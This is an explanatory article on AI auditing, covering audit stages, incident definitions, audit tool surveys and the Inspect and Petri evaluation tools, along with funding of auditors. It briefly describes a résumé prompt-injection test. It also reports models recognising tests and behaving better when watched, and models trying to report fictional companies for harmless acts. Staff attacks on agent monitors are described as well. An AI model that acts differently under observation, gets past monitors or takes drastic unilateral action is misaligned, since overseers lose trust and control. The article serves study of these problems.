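# AI auditing tools and the use of incident data in audits and risk analysis

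## What an AI audit is and what counts as an incident

AI auditing means checking an artificial intelligence system, or the company behind it, against a stated claim or standard. The auditor may be a team inside the company, a hired firm, a regulator, a university group or a newspaper. The system may be anything from software that ranks job applicants to the general-purpose models behind chatbots. A related practice is collecting records of incidents, which are cases in which an AI system did harm or nearly did. The best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database, opened in 2020 and was modeled partly on aviation's records of accidents and close calls.

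AI auditing and the study of AI incidents are both young fields, and people in them still disagree about basic terms. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a study of AI auditing that included a survey of 152 people, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute said that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point". Practice has grown a good deal since then, but two people can still agree that a system "passed an audit" and mean quite different things.

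### Audits, evaluations, red teams and certificates

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can trust that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit more simply, as a comparison of how a product behaves with how it is expected to behave. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that an external audit must reach an outcome that people can act on, such as pass or fail. An AI audit is therefore an independent assessment of an AI system or its developer against a stated claim or standard, ending in a finding that someone can act on.

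Suppose a program that screens job applicants passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women. Calculating those rates is an evaluation, a measurement of how a system behaves or performs. To judge the results, an auditor needs a standard. A common one is the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. Here the women's rate is 0.7 of the men's (35 divided by 50), below the required 0.8, so the auditor has a finding.

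A red-team exercise is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail. For example, a tester might hide text in a résumé telling the language model to rate the candidate highly. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested how a résumé-screening system handled such embedded instructions, as well as requests from users who lacked permission to make them. Explicit permission rules and keeping résumé text separate from instructions reduced the system's compliance, though the reduction varied by model. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the system has none. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluations and red-teaming before release test for failures that somebody anticipated.

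In certification, which follows the audit, a certifying body states that a system or company met a standard. That statement is only as trustworthy as the audit behind it. Certificates also become outdated, and Brundage and colleagues want them to expire or be reviewed when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example because the developer has changed the model.

### Who does the auditing

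A company's own staff carry out an internal audit, ideally people outside the team that built the product. In the standard example, the press reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. People from outside the company carry out an external audit. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited several developers and providers of AI recruitment tools with their consent and made almost 300 recommendations (ICO, 2024).

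*Who Audits the Auditors?* divides audits more finely, by the auditor's relationship to the company. Internal teams, such as Amazon's, conduct first-party audits. Contractors conduct second-party audits, such as the one Northeastern University researchers did of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates for employers. Third-party auditors have no contract with the company. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, was a third-party auditor when it analysed Northpointe's scores for predicting which defendants would reoffend. Its journalists showed that the scores wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

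The pymetrics case started an argument about these labels. The company marketed the work as a "third-party audit", and many researchers objected in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees had co-authored it. But Raji and colleagues follow an older convention from other industries, in which the second party is a contractual counterparty, such as a public agency checking a product it is buying, and the third party is an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit. Under that convention, the Northeastern team's work could fairly be called a third-party audit, while ProPublica's work would not count as an audit.

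"Third-party" is probably best defined minimally, as a body that neither built the system nor sells or deploys it. Readers also need to know who paid for the audit, who controlled publication and how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose grading some of this with four assurance levels, based on how much confidence a finding deserves given the auditor's access and methods. They place the best current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

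### The seven stages, followed through a hiring system

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 audit tools, interviewed 35 practitioners and sorted the tools into seven audit stages. They based the stages on what the tools are for, so a real audit may skip a stage or return to one. The pymetrics audit and other work on hiring software show what each stage involves.

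An audit starts with discovering harms, which means working out which systems deserve scrutiny and what they may be doing to people. Outsiders often do not know where AI is in use, but incident databases, hotlines and court cases can help them find out. For example, an auditor choosing a hiring system to examine today would notice Workday, whose screening software virtually all Fortune 500 companies use. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

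An audit also needs a standard to judge the system against, and choosing one is harder than it looks. One of Ojewale and colleagues' interviewees asked, "What are we auditing for?" *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, took its standard from the company's own claim that it checked every model against the four-fifths rule before deployment and retrained any model that failed. Pymetrics used the minimum bias ratio for this check, which is the lowest group's selection rate divided by the highest group's. The four-fifths rule doesn't test whether a tool picks suitable people, so a program that picked candidates by lottery would tend to pass it and be useless to the employer. This is one reason to measure validity, meaning whether the tool picks suitable people, together with fairness, as *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026)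 proposes.

The third stage is gaining access. The Northeastern team could read pymetrics' source code. According to *Algorithm Audits*, the team's summary of the work, the main purpose was to find out whether that code faithfully carried out the four-fifths test. Few outsiders get this much access. Companies usually control the interfaces and data stores through which they let auditors in, which Ojewale and colleagues call "transparency infrastructure".

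Auditors also collect their own data by scraping websites, asking users to donate records or running simulated users. The Northeastern researchers tested pymetrics' system on deliberately biased data. Without a vendor's cooperation, a team can still run a paired test on the underlying language models by submitting résumés that differ in the name at the top and comparing the responses. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports such a test, with 24,024 paired postings for each of 14 models, and shows that the direction of the bias reversed across model generations. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a finding about one model holds for its successor. Strictly, a paired test is an evaluation, though the paper calls it an audit. It becomes part of an audit when someone compares the result with a standard.

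When auditors analyse a tool's performance, the choice of what to average can decide the result. For example, a hiring tool might screen applicants for two jobs, each with 100 applicants from group X and 100 from group Y. It selects 50 from X and 30 from Y for the first job, and 30 from X and 50 from Y for the second. The tool fails the four-fifths rule for each job, with a selection-rate ratio of 0.6. If the auditors pool the two jobs, both groups have 80 selections out of 200, so the ratio is 1 and the tool passes.

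Something close to this seems to have happened. HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* reports that a Stanford-led team studied about 4 million job applications and found that a tool can pass a bias audit in aggregate while screening out Black and Asian candidates for particular roles. A blog post by Classet, a less reliable source, says the vendor was pymetrics and the problem affected roughly one role in ten, across 1,746 job postings. If that is right, it need not contradict the 2020 audit, because the Northeastern team mainly checked whether the code did what the company described, while the Stanford-led team looked at what happened to applicants.

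Next the auditor has to report the results. Brundage and colleagues want the report to give the audit's scope, its assurance level, the reasoning, the conditions under which the conclusions hold, and recommendations. The pymetrics audit appeared at an academic conference with its full method and results. HireVue, another screening company, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it, then let people read the report only if they accepted a non-disclosure agreement. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings.

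The last stage is pressing for change. Every company the ICO audited accepted its recommendations in full or in part, although accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out. A regulator also has a standing that university groups and newspapers lack. Outside auditors like these depend on publicity, lawsuits and organised users, and they get little help from existing tools, most of which are for standard-setting and performance analysis.

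### Incidents, near misses and hazards

Using past harm to decide what to audit requires first deciding which events to record. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. "Alleged" means that the editors record documented allegations without ruling on whether they are true. Under the editors' but-for test, a system is implicated if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the main cause.

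The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if harm has occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Psychological injury and damage to reputation also count.

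One of Atherton and McGregor's examples separates the definitions. A fraudster uses a cloned voice to talk someone into transferring money, and a bank employee steps in before the payment goes through. The AI Incident Database would count this as an incident, provided the sources document the chain of events and the intervention. Under the OECD's wording it is a hazard, because no money was lost. (If the customer suffered serious distress, one could argue that harm to health had already occurred. Real cases are often untidy in this way.)

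The bank case is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Atherton and McGregor also require that something outside the system prevented the harm. They count it as a near harm when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not when the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because then a safeguard worked as designed.

The OECD defines a hazard as any event or circumstance involving an AI system that could plausibly lead to an incident. This includes near misses and conditions that have not yet produced any event, such as a flaw in a system's design or training. The AI Incident Database files most such conditions as "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, explain that the database had built up a backlog of submissions that described a risk but no event.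 Anyone comparing totals from the two organisations has to match up their categories first. The OECD's own monitor labels incidents and hazards separately, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, so even a count from that one source depends on whether the analyst includes hazards.

"Incident" has a different meaning in aviation, where it is closer to an AI near miss. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* explains that an aviation "accident" involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an "incident" is a case where the risk of an accident rises substantially, such as a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out.

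The definitions are hard to apply to real records. One set of annotations in the AI Incident Database marks 41 incidents as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on a definition as of July 2025 and adopted a working one that includes near misses. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues still list the boundary between incident and near miss as an open problem. Laws mostly define narrower categories of serious event. The wider definition looks more useful for choosing what to audit, since a near miss can expose the same fault as a disaster, but comparisons of how much harm systems have done need to count near misses separately.

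### Severity, exposure and risk

Severity is how bad the harm was, scored on a stated scale. Perset and Aranda use broad categories. An incident is serious if, for example, someone dies, and it is a disaster if it disrupts a community or society enough that it may test or exceed its capacity to cope. Other scales might be based on how many people were affected, how much money was lost or whether the damage can be undone.

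Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. The simplest method is to multiply them, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of a harm scored at 100 carries the same risk as a 1-in-10 chance of a harm scored at 1. Agreeing on severity scores is difficult because there is no accepted way to compare, say, wrongful job rejections with a broken leg.

Likelihood in turn depends on exposure, or how much people use a system, counted in miles, sessions, decisions or users. The AI Incident Database gives the example of air travel, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Suppose one hiring tool has 20 documented wrongful rejections in a million applications, and another has 5 in ten thousand. The second tool has a quarter as many incidents but 25 times the incident rate (incidents per unit of exposure). Multiplying exposure, incident rate and average severity gives an estimate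 of total expected harm.

### From incident to audit and back

Auditors can use incident records to decide where to look, but the records seldom show why a system failed. Ojewale and colleagues note that incident databases often rely on second-hand reports and may not examine causes in depth. An auditor with enough access to the system can look for the cause, and the developer or the employer can then retrain the system, add a test, restrict its use or withdraw it.

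Partnership on AI gives a simple example of how an incident record can lead to a new test. A woman in China was publicly shamed for jaywalking because an image recognition system had detected her picture on the side of a bus. An engineer building a self-driving car could read that record and add pictures of people on vehicles to the car's safety tests. The car may still fail in a new way once it is on the road. A serious enough failure should prompt what Brundage and colleagues call an event-triggered review, an audit that follows a significant incident or another major change.

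## Which audit tools exist and which stages of an audit lack them

The seven stages of an audit need very different tools. A journalist collecting evidence about a hiring system may want software that can read thousands of web pages, while a group trying to get the system withdrawn may want a database of court cases. Ojewale and colleagues, whose survey is the source of the seven stages, made the broadest count of available tools. They define an audit tool as any software, service, framework or other artefact used to audit AI systems. This definition includes both programs that measure bias and statements of ethical principles.

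Earlier surveys were narrower. Ojewale and colleagues recount that Lee and Singh compared six open-source fairness toolkits in 2021, and that Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) read the documentation of 27 "AI ethics" toolkits and criticised their narrow technical framing. Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Users' Needs in Interactive Bias Auditing Tools*, listed what users need from bias-auditing software and compared existing tools with that list. *Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed 152 people about the tools they used and found that 62% used existing ones such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. Most auditors therefore had access to measurement tools but had to design the rest of the audit themselves.

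### How the researchers found 390 tools

Ojewale and colleagues began their search in August 2022 with tools that their interviewees mentioned, then looked through academic audit studies, news articles, government reports, legal case files and existing lists. They found 148 tools in this first search, 79 of which they already knew from their own work. For the academic studies, they could draw on their own literature review, published as the companion paper *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which describes the practical side of AI auditing as "muddled and imprecise".

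They sorted these into 21 provisional categories and then searched Google and the code-sharing site GitHub for more, concentrating on categories with few examples. They read the Google results 30 at a time and stopped after two pages in a row without an audit tool. By October 2022 they had added 181 tools, and by September 2023 another 61, for a total of 390. The final scheme has 30 main categories, grouped into the seven stages.

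The team searched hardest for tools in the stages where they had found the fewest, so the small counts for those stages probably don't come from a lack of searching. If anything, the method understates the imbalance between stages. The search may still have missed tools in other languages, because the researchers searched mainly in English. A few trial searches in other languages found nothing new, but they think such tools likely exist. They also couldn't count software that companies build for their own auditors and never advertise.

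Alongside the search, the team held 27 interviews, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes, with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and charities. The team recruited them through professional networks and referrals, and asked which tools they used, why they chose or built them, and what they wished they had. Twenty-two of the interviews were in North America and five in Europe, and about a quarter of the 35 people were government staff in a single group interview. The interviews are good evidence of what goes wrong in audits, but not of how common each problem is.

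### How many tools each stage has

The counts below come from the text of the 390-tool version of the paper. They add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage.

| Stage | Tools | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering harms | 43 | AI Incident Database; Algorithm Tips, a list of systems in use in the US |
| Setting a standard | 184 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
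| Gaining access | 12 | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
| Collecting data | 42 | Selenium, which operates a web browser automatically |
| Analysing performance | 116 | Fairlearn, for measuring fairness |
| Reporting results | 2 | Google's Facets, for visualising datasets |
| Pressing for change | 13 | Para, an app that helps gig drivers avoid bad offers |

A summary table in the same version has slightly higher counts, such as 194 for standards and 126 for performance analysis, but the stages rank in the same order.

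Ojewale and colleagues report six times as many tools for evaluation as for harms discovery, communication and advocacy. The ratio holds only if tools for standards, access and data collection all count as evaluation, which gives 354 tools against 58. Performance analysis tools alone still outnumber those for the three neglected stages, but only by two to one.

The large number of tools for setting standards includes 75 statements of principle and 41 checklists or other self-assessments. Only 8% of the tools in this stage contain any code or data, and just six help auditors set standards together with the people a system affects. An auditor checking whether a hiring program treats applicants fairly will find many documents that support fairness but far fewer with guidance on what to measure.

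In other stages, auditors can have much more capacity than the number of tools suggests. The four tools that programmers had copied most often on GitHub were Scrapy, Selenium, Appium and CARLA. The first three are general-purpose programs for collecting web pages and for operating browsers or phone apps, and the fourth is a driving simulator. One program like Selenium can serve hundreds of audits. There are only two tools for reporting results, but anyone can write up an audit in a word processor. Asking auditors what they could not do helps identify real shortages.

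### What the auditors could not do

Many interviewees raised access and legal risk, and much of the remaining trouble was with ordinary data work. A government auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that "90% of the work is figuring out what different tables are", along with what the columns mean and whether it makes sense to join them. The survey found no tools designed to help auditors manage or clean data, but it evidently missed at least one attempt, Meerkat. Stanford HAI's *AI Audit Challenge Finalists* describes Meerkat as a free programming library that helps auditors compute statistics on subgroups from images, video and long texts, and lets people who can't program take part.

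Auditors who collect data from websites use scrapers, programs that read pages automatically and extract the parts of interest. A journalist in the study had templates for scrapers but nearly always had to customise them and then keep repairing them. "They break all the time with all these edge cases," the journalist said. Every newsroom that runs its own scraper spends time on such repairs, and grants for new tools seldom cover them. Another proposal from the interviews was to put expiry dates on tools, so that nobody relies on one after its maintainers have left.

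Of the 116 performance analysis tools in the survey, 63 measure accuracy or safety, 33 are meant to explain a model's behaviour and 27 measure fairness. Only two support qualitative analysis, such as reading through a system's answers and working out what kinds of mistake it makes. Ojewale and colleagues also noticed that tools often don't test whether a system works at all. If a company sold software that it claimed could detect "criminality" from a photograph, an auditor could calculate the error rate for every ethnic group without asking whether anyone can detect criminality that way. They warn that such an audit can make a dubious product look respectable.

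Some interviewees doubted the testing methods. Auditors often test a system on invented inputs, changing one detail at a time, but one government auditor said "they might not be realistic combinations of features" for the system's real users. Others wanted to inspect the code behind a result. This is harder for performance analysis than for most stages because about 30% of performance analysis tools are proprietary, compared with 22% of all tools. Among explanation tools, 42% are proprietary.

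The survey also found no registry where people could look up finished audits. For example, an employer considering pymetrics' software would need to know about both the 2020 audit and the later study of job applications, which reached different conclusions because they addressed different questions.

Many auditors had given up on existing tools and built their own, often because nothing available fitted the system or could handle data on millions of users. One internal auditor had another reason. If the auditor's team had built the testing system, colleagues couldn't easily go elsewhere for a second opinion. "That gives you power," the auditor said. A shared public toolkit would do little to give internal auditors this power, but it would help outsiders who have neither the staff nor the data to build their own.

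### How a SHAP score can mislead an auditor

The most popular performance-analysis tool on GitHub was SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which scores how much each input contributed to a model's output. Ojewale and colleagues note that official guidance often recommends such explanation tools. They also cite Kumar and colleagues (2020), who argue that the scores are easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for judging whether a procedure was fair or telling people how to get a better result.

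SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It adds a model's inputs one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. These changes depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over every possible order. Input *i* gets the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where S is the set of inputs already added and v(S) is the model's expected output given only those inputs.

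Suppose a hiring model gives every applicant 40 points, plus 30 more if the applicant has both a degree and five years' experience. An applicant with both scores 70, and one with neither scores 40. To divide the 30-point difference between the two qualifications, the software starts with neither and adds them one at a time. If it adds the degree first, the degree contributes 0 points and the experience contributes 30. If it adds the experience first, the contributions swap. Averaging the two orders gives each qualification 15 points, which is a fair way to share the credit.

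SHAP correctly divides the credit for one score among the inputs, but it is a poor guide to how the score would change if an input changed, which is what applicants and auditors want to know. Suppose a model adds 30 points only when an applicant has both a degree and a second attribute, and SHAP credits 15 points to each. An applicant who has neither might read "degree: +15" and get a degree, which on its own would add nothing. An auditor might conclude that losing the degree would lower a successful applicant's score by 15 points, when it would lower it by 30.

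Correlated inputs can also lead two auditors to report opposite findings about the same model, even if both calculate valid Shapley values. For example, a model might receive both race and postcode but use only the postcode, in a city where each postcode is home to a single racial group. To work out what the model would do without knowing the postcode, the software has to fill one in. Race gets none of the credit for the prediction if the software draws postcodes at random from the whole city, but half if it draws only postcodes that fit the applicant's race.

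Most hiring models don't receive race as an input, so race can't appear in their SHAP scores even if postcode is a close proxy for it. An auditor checking for discrimination would do better to compare selection rates between racial groups first, which would reveal a difference whatever the model's inputs, and then use SHAP for ideas about where the difference comes from.

### Inspect: running tests that somebody has written

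Ojewale and colleagues finished collecting tools in September 2023, and their list included OpenAI's Evals, an open framework for testing language models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, released a newer framework, Inspect, in May 2024. Inspect is free, works with more than 20 model providers and includes over 200 ready-made evaluations. The institute develops it with Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

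An evaluation in Inspect has three parts. The dataset is usually a table in which each row pairs a question or task with a target, which is the right answer or guidance for scoring. The solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model, either by sending the question once or by letting the model work through a long task with other software. The scorer compares the answer with the target. Inspect then produces a log of every exchange and score, with summary figures such as accuracy.

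One of the institute's examples tests advice on computer security. One question asks how to store passwords, and the target answer is to use strong hashing algorithms with salt (methods that scramble each password so that a thief can't read it). A correct answer could be worded in many ways, so the scorer uses a language model to grade it. By default, this is the same model that gave the answer. Anyone using Inspect for an audit should name a separate grader instead.

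In a harder example, the model must use a locked-down computer, called a sandbox, to find a hidden piece of text. The model issues a command, reads the result and decides what to try next. In the institute's version, it can submit up to three answers, and the run ends after 30 messages if it hasn't succeeded. Marking is simple because the answer either contains the hidden text or doesn't. The sandbox is a safety measure, since nobody has checked the commands the model runs.

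Inspect also reports the standard error, a measure of how much a result might vary by chance. If a model gets 40 of 50 questions right, its accuracy is 80% with a standard error of about six percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Two models that score 80% and 85% on such a short test may well be equally good.

The paired résumé test from the hiring example would fit this format. The dataset would hold the pairs of résumés, the solver would prompt the model to rate each one, and the scorer would record the ratings. The auditor would still have to compare the pairs and decide how large a gap counts as discrimination. Inspect mainly supports the performance-analysis stage. It also partly provides the inspectable, repeatable methods that the interviewees asked for, because another team can run the same file on the same model and read the logs of both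 runs.

### Petri: using one model to test another

With Inspect, someone has to write the test. In October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Petri, a tool that leaves most of this work to a language model. The current version of Petri runs on top of Inspect, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes how it works.

Petri uses three models. An auditor runs a conversation with the target, which is the model under test, and a judge scores the conversation. A researcher starts by writing a seed, a paragraph in ordinary English about a situation to explore. Petri has more than 170 built-in seeds, including one that checks whether the target flatters and encourages a user during a manic episode.

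The auditor uses that paragraph to invent a user, write the target's standing instructions and begin a conversation. If the scenario calls for the target to read emails or search files, the auditor makes up the software and its results, so nobody has to build a working version. When the target refuses something, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach. A conversation can last up to 30 turns by default.

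The judge then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as unprompted flattery or deception. It gives a written reason for each score, citing particular messages. Researchers use the scores to find the transcripts worth reading. Running all the built-in seeds typically takes a few hours and costs enough that Meridian Labs suggests starting with a handful.

For a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. In a follow-up on whistleblowing, the researchers gave models routine work inside fictional companies, such as summarising documents, and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. They then varied one factor at a time. Models were more likely to report the company when their instructions gave them more freedom to act and when the company's leaders were involved in the wrongdoing. But some also tried to report companies for dumping clean water into the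 ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that these models were following a familiar story pattern more than weighing up harm. A test with a fixed list of right answers would probably not have revealed this.

Meridian Labs calls each run of Petri an audit, but without a standard for judging the scores, a run is an evaluation. Petri is mostly useful for performance analysis. It also helps somewhat with data collection by simulating users, and it can help discover harms when a seed instruction produces unexpected behavior. It would not help a newsroom find out which employers use a hiring model.

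### How far to trust an automated auditor

One way to measure an auditing agent's accuracy is to give it a model with a known fault and see how often it finds the fault. Anthropic tried something like this with three agents that preceded Petri. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that they uncovered hidden goals, built safety evaluations and found concerning behaviour. This is good evidence that such agents can find real problems. Knowing how often they miss problems is just as important for an audit, because a clean result from an agent that misses most faults is very weak evidence that a model has none.

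Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, since the absolute values depend on how many seeds could plausibly provoke the behaviour. Adding 50 seeds about flattery would probably raise every model's average flattery score without any change in the models, so the scores can't be read as failure rates.

The judge is another source of error. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that judges often come from the same underlying models that Petri is testing and may share their biases, for instance by scoring ambiguous replies too harshly. For the 2026 comparison, Anthropic used two auditors and three judges from different companies. Both auditors ran all 181 seeds against each target, producing 362 transcripts. All three judges scored every transcript, for 1,086 sets of scores per target. Using several judges makes it less likely that one judge's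 biases decide the ranking, but it can't remove a bias that all three share.

Many models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result, and this problem has received the most attention. Anthropic tried rewriting the seeds with more concrete detail and less obvious temptations, and adding a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and triggers a rewrite if it seems implausible. Researchers measured how often targets said outright that they were being tested. On Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced this rate by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. With both, a model that used to mention the test in 40 out of 100 conversations would do so in about 21.

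That is a real improvement, but models can still recognise many tests, and may do so without writing that they have. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative under the more realistic conditions. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had overlooked the temptation because it now came later and among duller material. An auditor who saw only the scores could easily have mistaken the drop for better behaviour.

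Users can also change the test conditions, for example by turning on the realism filter, which Meridian Labs leaves off by default. Two teams that both publish Petri results may therefore have run rather different tests. A newer add-on, Dish, goes further than the filter by running the test with the model's real standing instructions and surrounding software. This should bring results closer to what customers get, and partly addresses the old complaint about unrealistic inputs.

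Who runs the tool also matters. In Anthropic's pilot, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic acknowledged that Sonnet's tendency to speculate about tests complicated the comparison. The result may be right, but Anthropic had written the test and chosen the marking scheme for a comparison in which its own model came first. Mitchell (2026) reported in May 2026, in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, that Anthropic had transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. Anthropic gave neutrality as a reason for the move. Outsiders had already found the tool useful, and the UK AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

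### Whether the gap outside evaluation has narrowed

A proper answer would require repeating the 2023 count. A rough judgement from the newer tools is that the gap has narrowed a little for discovering harms and hardly at all for reporting results and pressing for change. Evaluation has advanced so quickly that the imbalance between stages is probably larger than it was in 2023.

The progress on harms comes mostly from tools that involve ordinary users. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a system that lets people look for, discuss and report biased or harmful output from image generators. In a three-week trial, 45 users examined Stable Diffusion. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, worked with teachers in Hawai'i to design auditing tools for their community. Projects like these can find harms that a researcher writing seeds would not think of, but they are small, and someone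 has to recruit and support the participants.

Incident records offer an easier way to link the stages. Anthropic recommends real-world incidents as one source of ideas for new Petri seeds, so a report of a chatbot encouraging a delusional user could become a scenario for testing other chatbots the same week. The incident would first have to be recorded publicly, in enough detail for someone to reconstruct it.

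Auditors also wanted a central place to find tools. The OECD now runs something close to this, the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI, which has an entry for Inspect. It lists tools, but a buyer of hiring software would be more interested in a catalogue of audits.

Coverage is uneven even within evaluation. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop abstract based on the same 35 interviews and a count of over 400 tools, still finds too little support for communication, advocacy and the discovery of harms. It adds that evaluation tools often work in a single language. Its author and colleagues built tests in six languages and found that the performance of language models varied markedly between languages. A chatbot that passes in English may therefore fail people who use it in another language, and an English-only audit would not detect the problem.

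It is also unclear how much difference the existing tools make. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) examined 37 publications that evaluated tools for responsible AI. Most focused on whether the tools were easy to use and included little about whether they changed how anyone develops AI. In the last stages of an audit, a lack of funding may be a bigger problem than a lack of software. Ojewale and colleagues' interviewees particularly cited funding when explaining why findings fail to have an effect.

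## Money, staff, access and legal protection for auditors

Whether auditors are short of resources depends on the auditor and the resource. Since Ojewale and colleagues published their interviews in 2024, a great deal of money has gone into checking frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) and the companies that build them. No comparable sum seems to have reached the newsrooms, universities and charities that audit hiring software or welfare systems.

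### Money and who provides it

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 to make outside audits of frontier developers effective and universal. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that it had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff and two years of operating costs. The target comes to roughly $460,000 per person per year. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans some pilot audits but mostly does research on how to audit. Even the full $13 million would therefore pay for very few audits.

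METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has much more funding. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, for work that includes risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier companies' employees. AVERI accepts money from some of those employees if they are not executives, but no single donor provides most of its funding. METR also uses a lot of free model access from AI companies, and five companies have offered AVERI credits for the same purpose. This makes the auditors dependent on the companies they test, but paying full price would mean giving donors' money to those companies.

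The largest sums come from Anthropic, which itself needs auditing, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year.

According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay its evaluator, Accenture, directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on its client. Accenture also has a reason to avoid findings that would take Claude off the market, because its own staff rely on it. Since Accenture deploys Claude, it isn't a third party even in the minimal sense. The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's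 *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic concedes part of the problem, saying that it would prefer pooled or government funding but is paying directly because neither exists yet.

With pooled funding, developers might all pay into one fund in proportion to their revenue, and the fund would choose and pay each company's auditor. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a related Anthropic proposal to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that no company can shop for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement for the same reason. They would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and would impose cooling-off periods on people who move between AI companies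 and audit firms in either direction.

Financial auditors also take their fees from the companies they audit. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* points to reputation as the safeguard, since one fraud can destroy an auditor. Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing off on Enron's accounts, but the risk to its reputation had not stopped it from signing. The United States then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors, and AVERI intends to work on proposals for an equivalent in AI.

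### Staff

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team must include every role on the development team. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team can't audit a role it lacks. For example, a team of statisticians could measure a model's error rates without noticing that engineers had filtered the training data badly.

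The rule is less demanding than it sounds. The audit team has to match the range of skills but can be far smaller, because one experienced data engineer can review the work of many. Even covering that range with a small team is hard for the existing organisations. Brundage's launch post names seven people on AVERI's staff, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts METR's team inside Anthropic at six.

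Small teams have still found problems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Later in 2026, as METR reported in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI in three weeks, with a similar result. A team of one or two is evidently enough for a narrow question like "can an agent get past this monitor?" Chiodo's rule makes more sense for a broad claim, such as "this company manages its risks well", because a weakness in any department could make it false.

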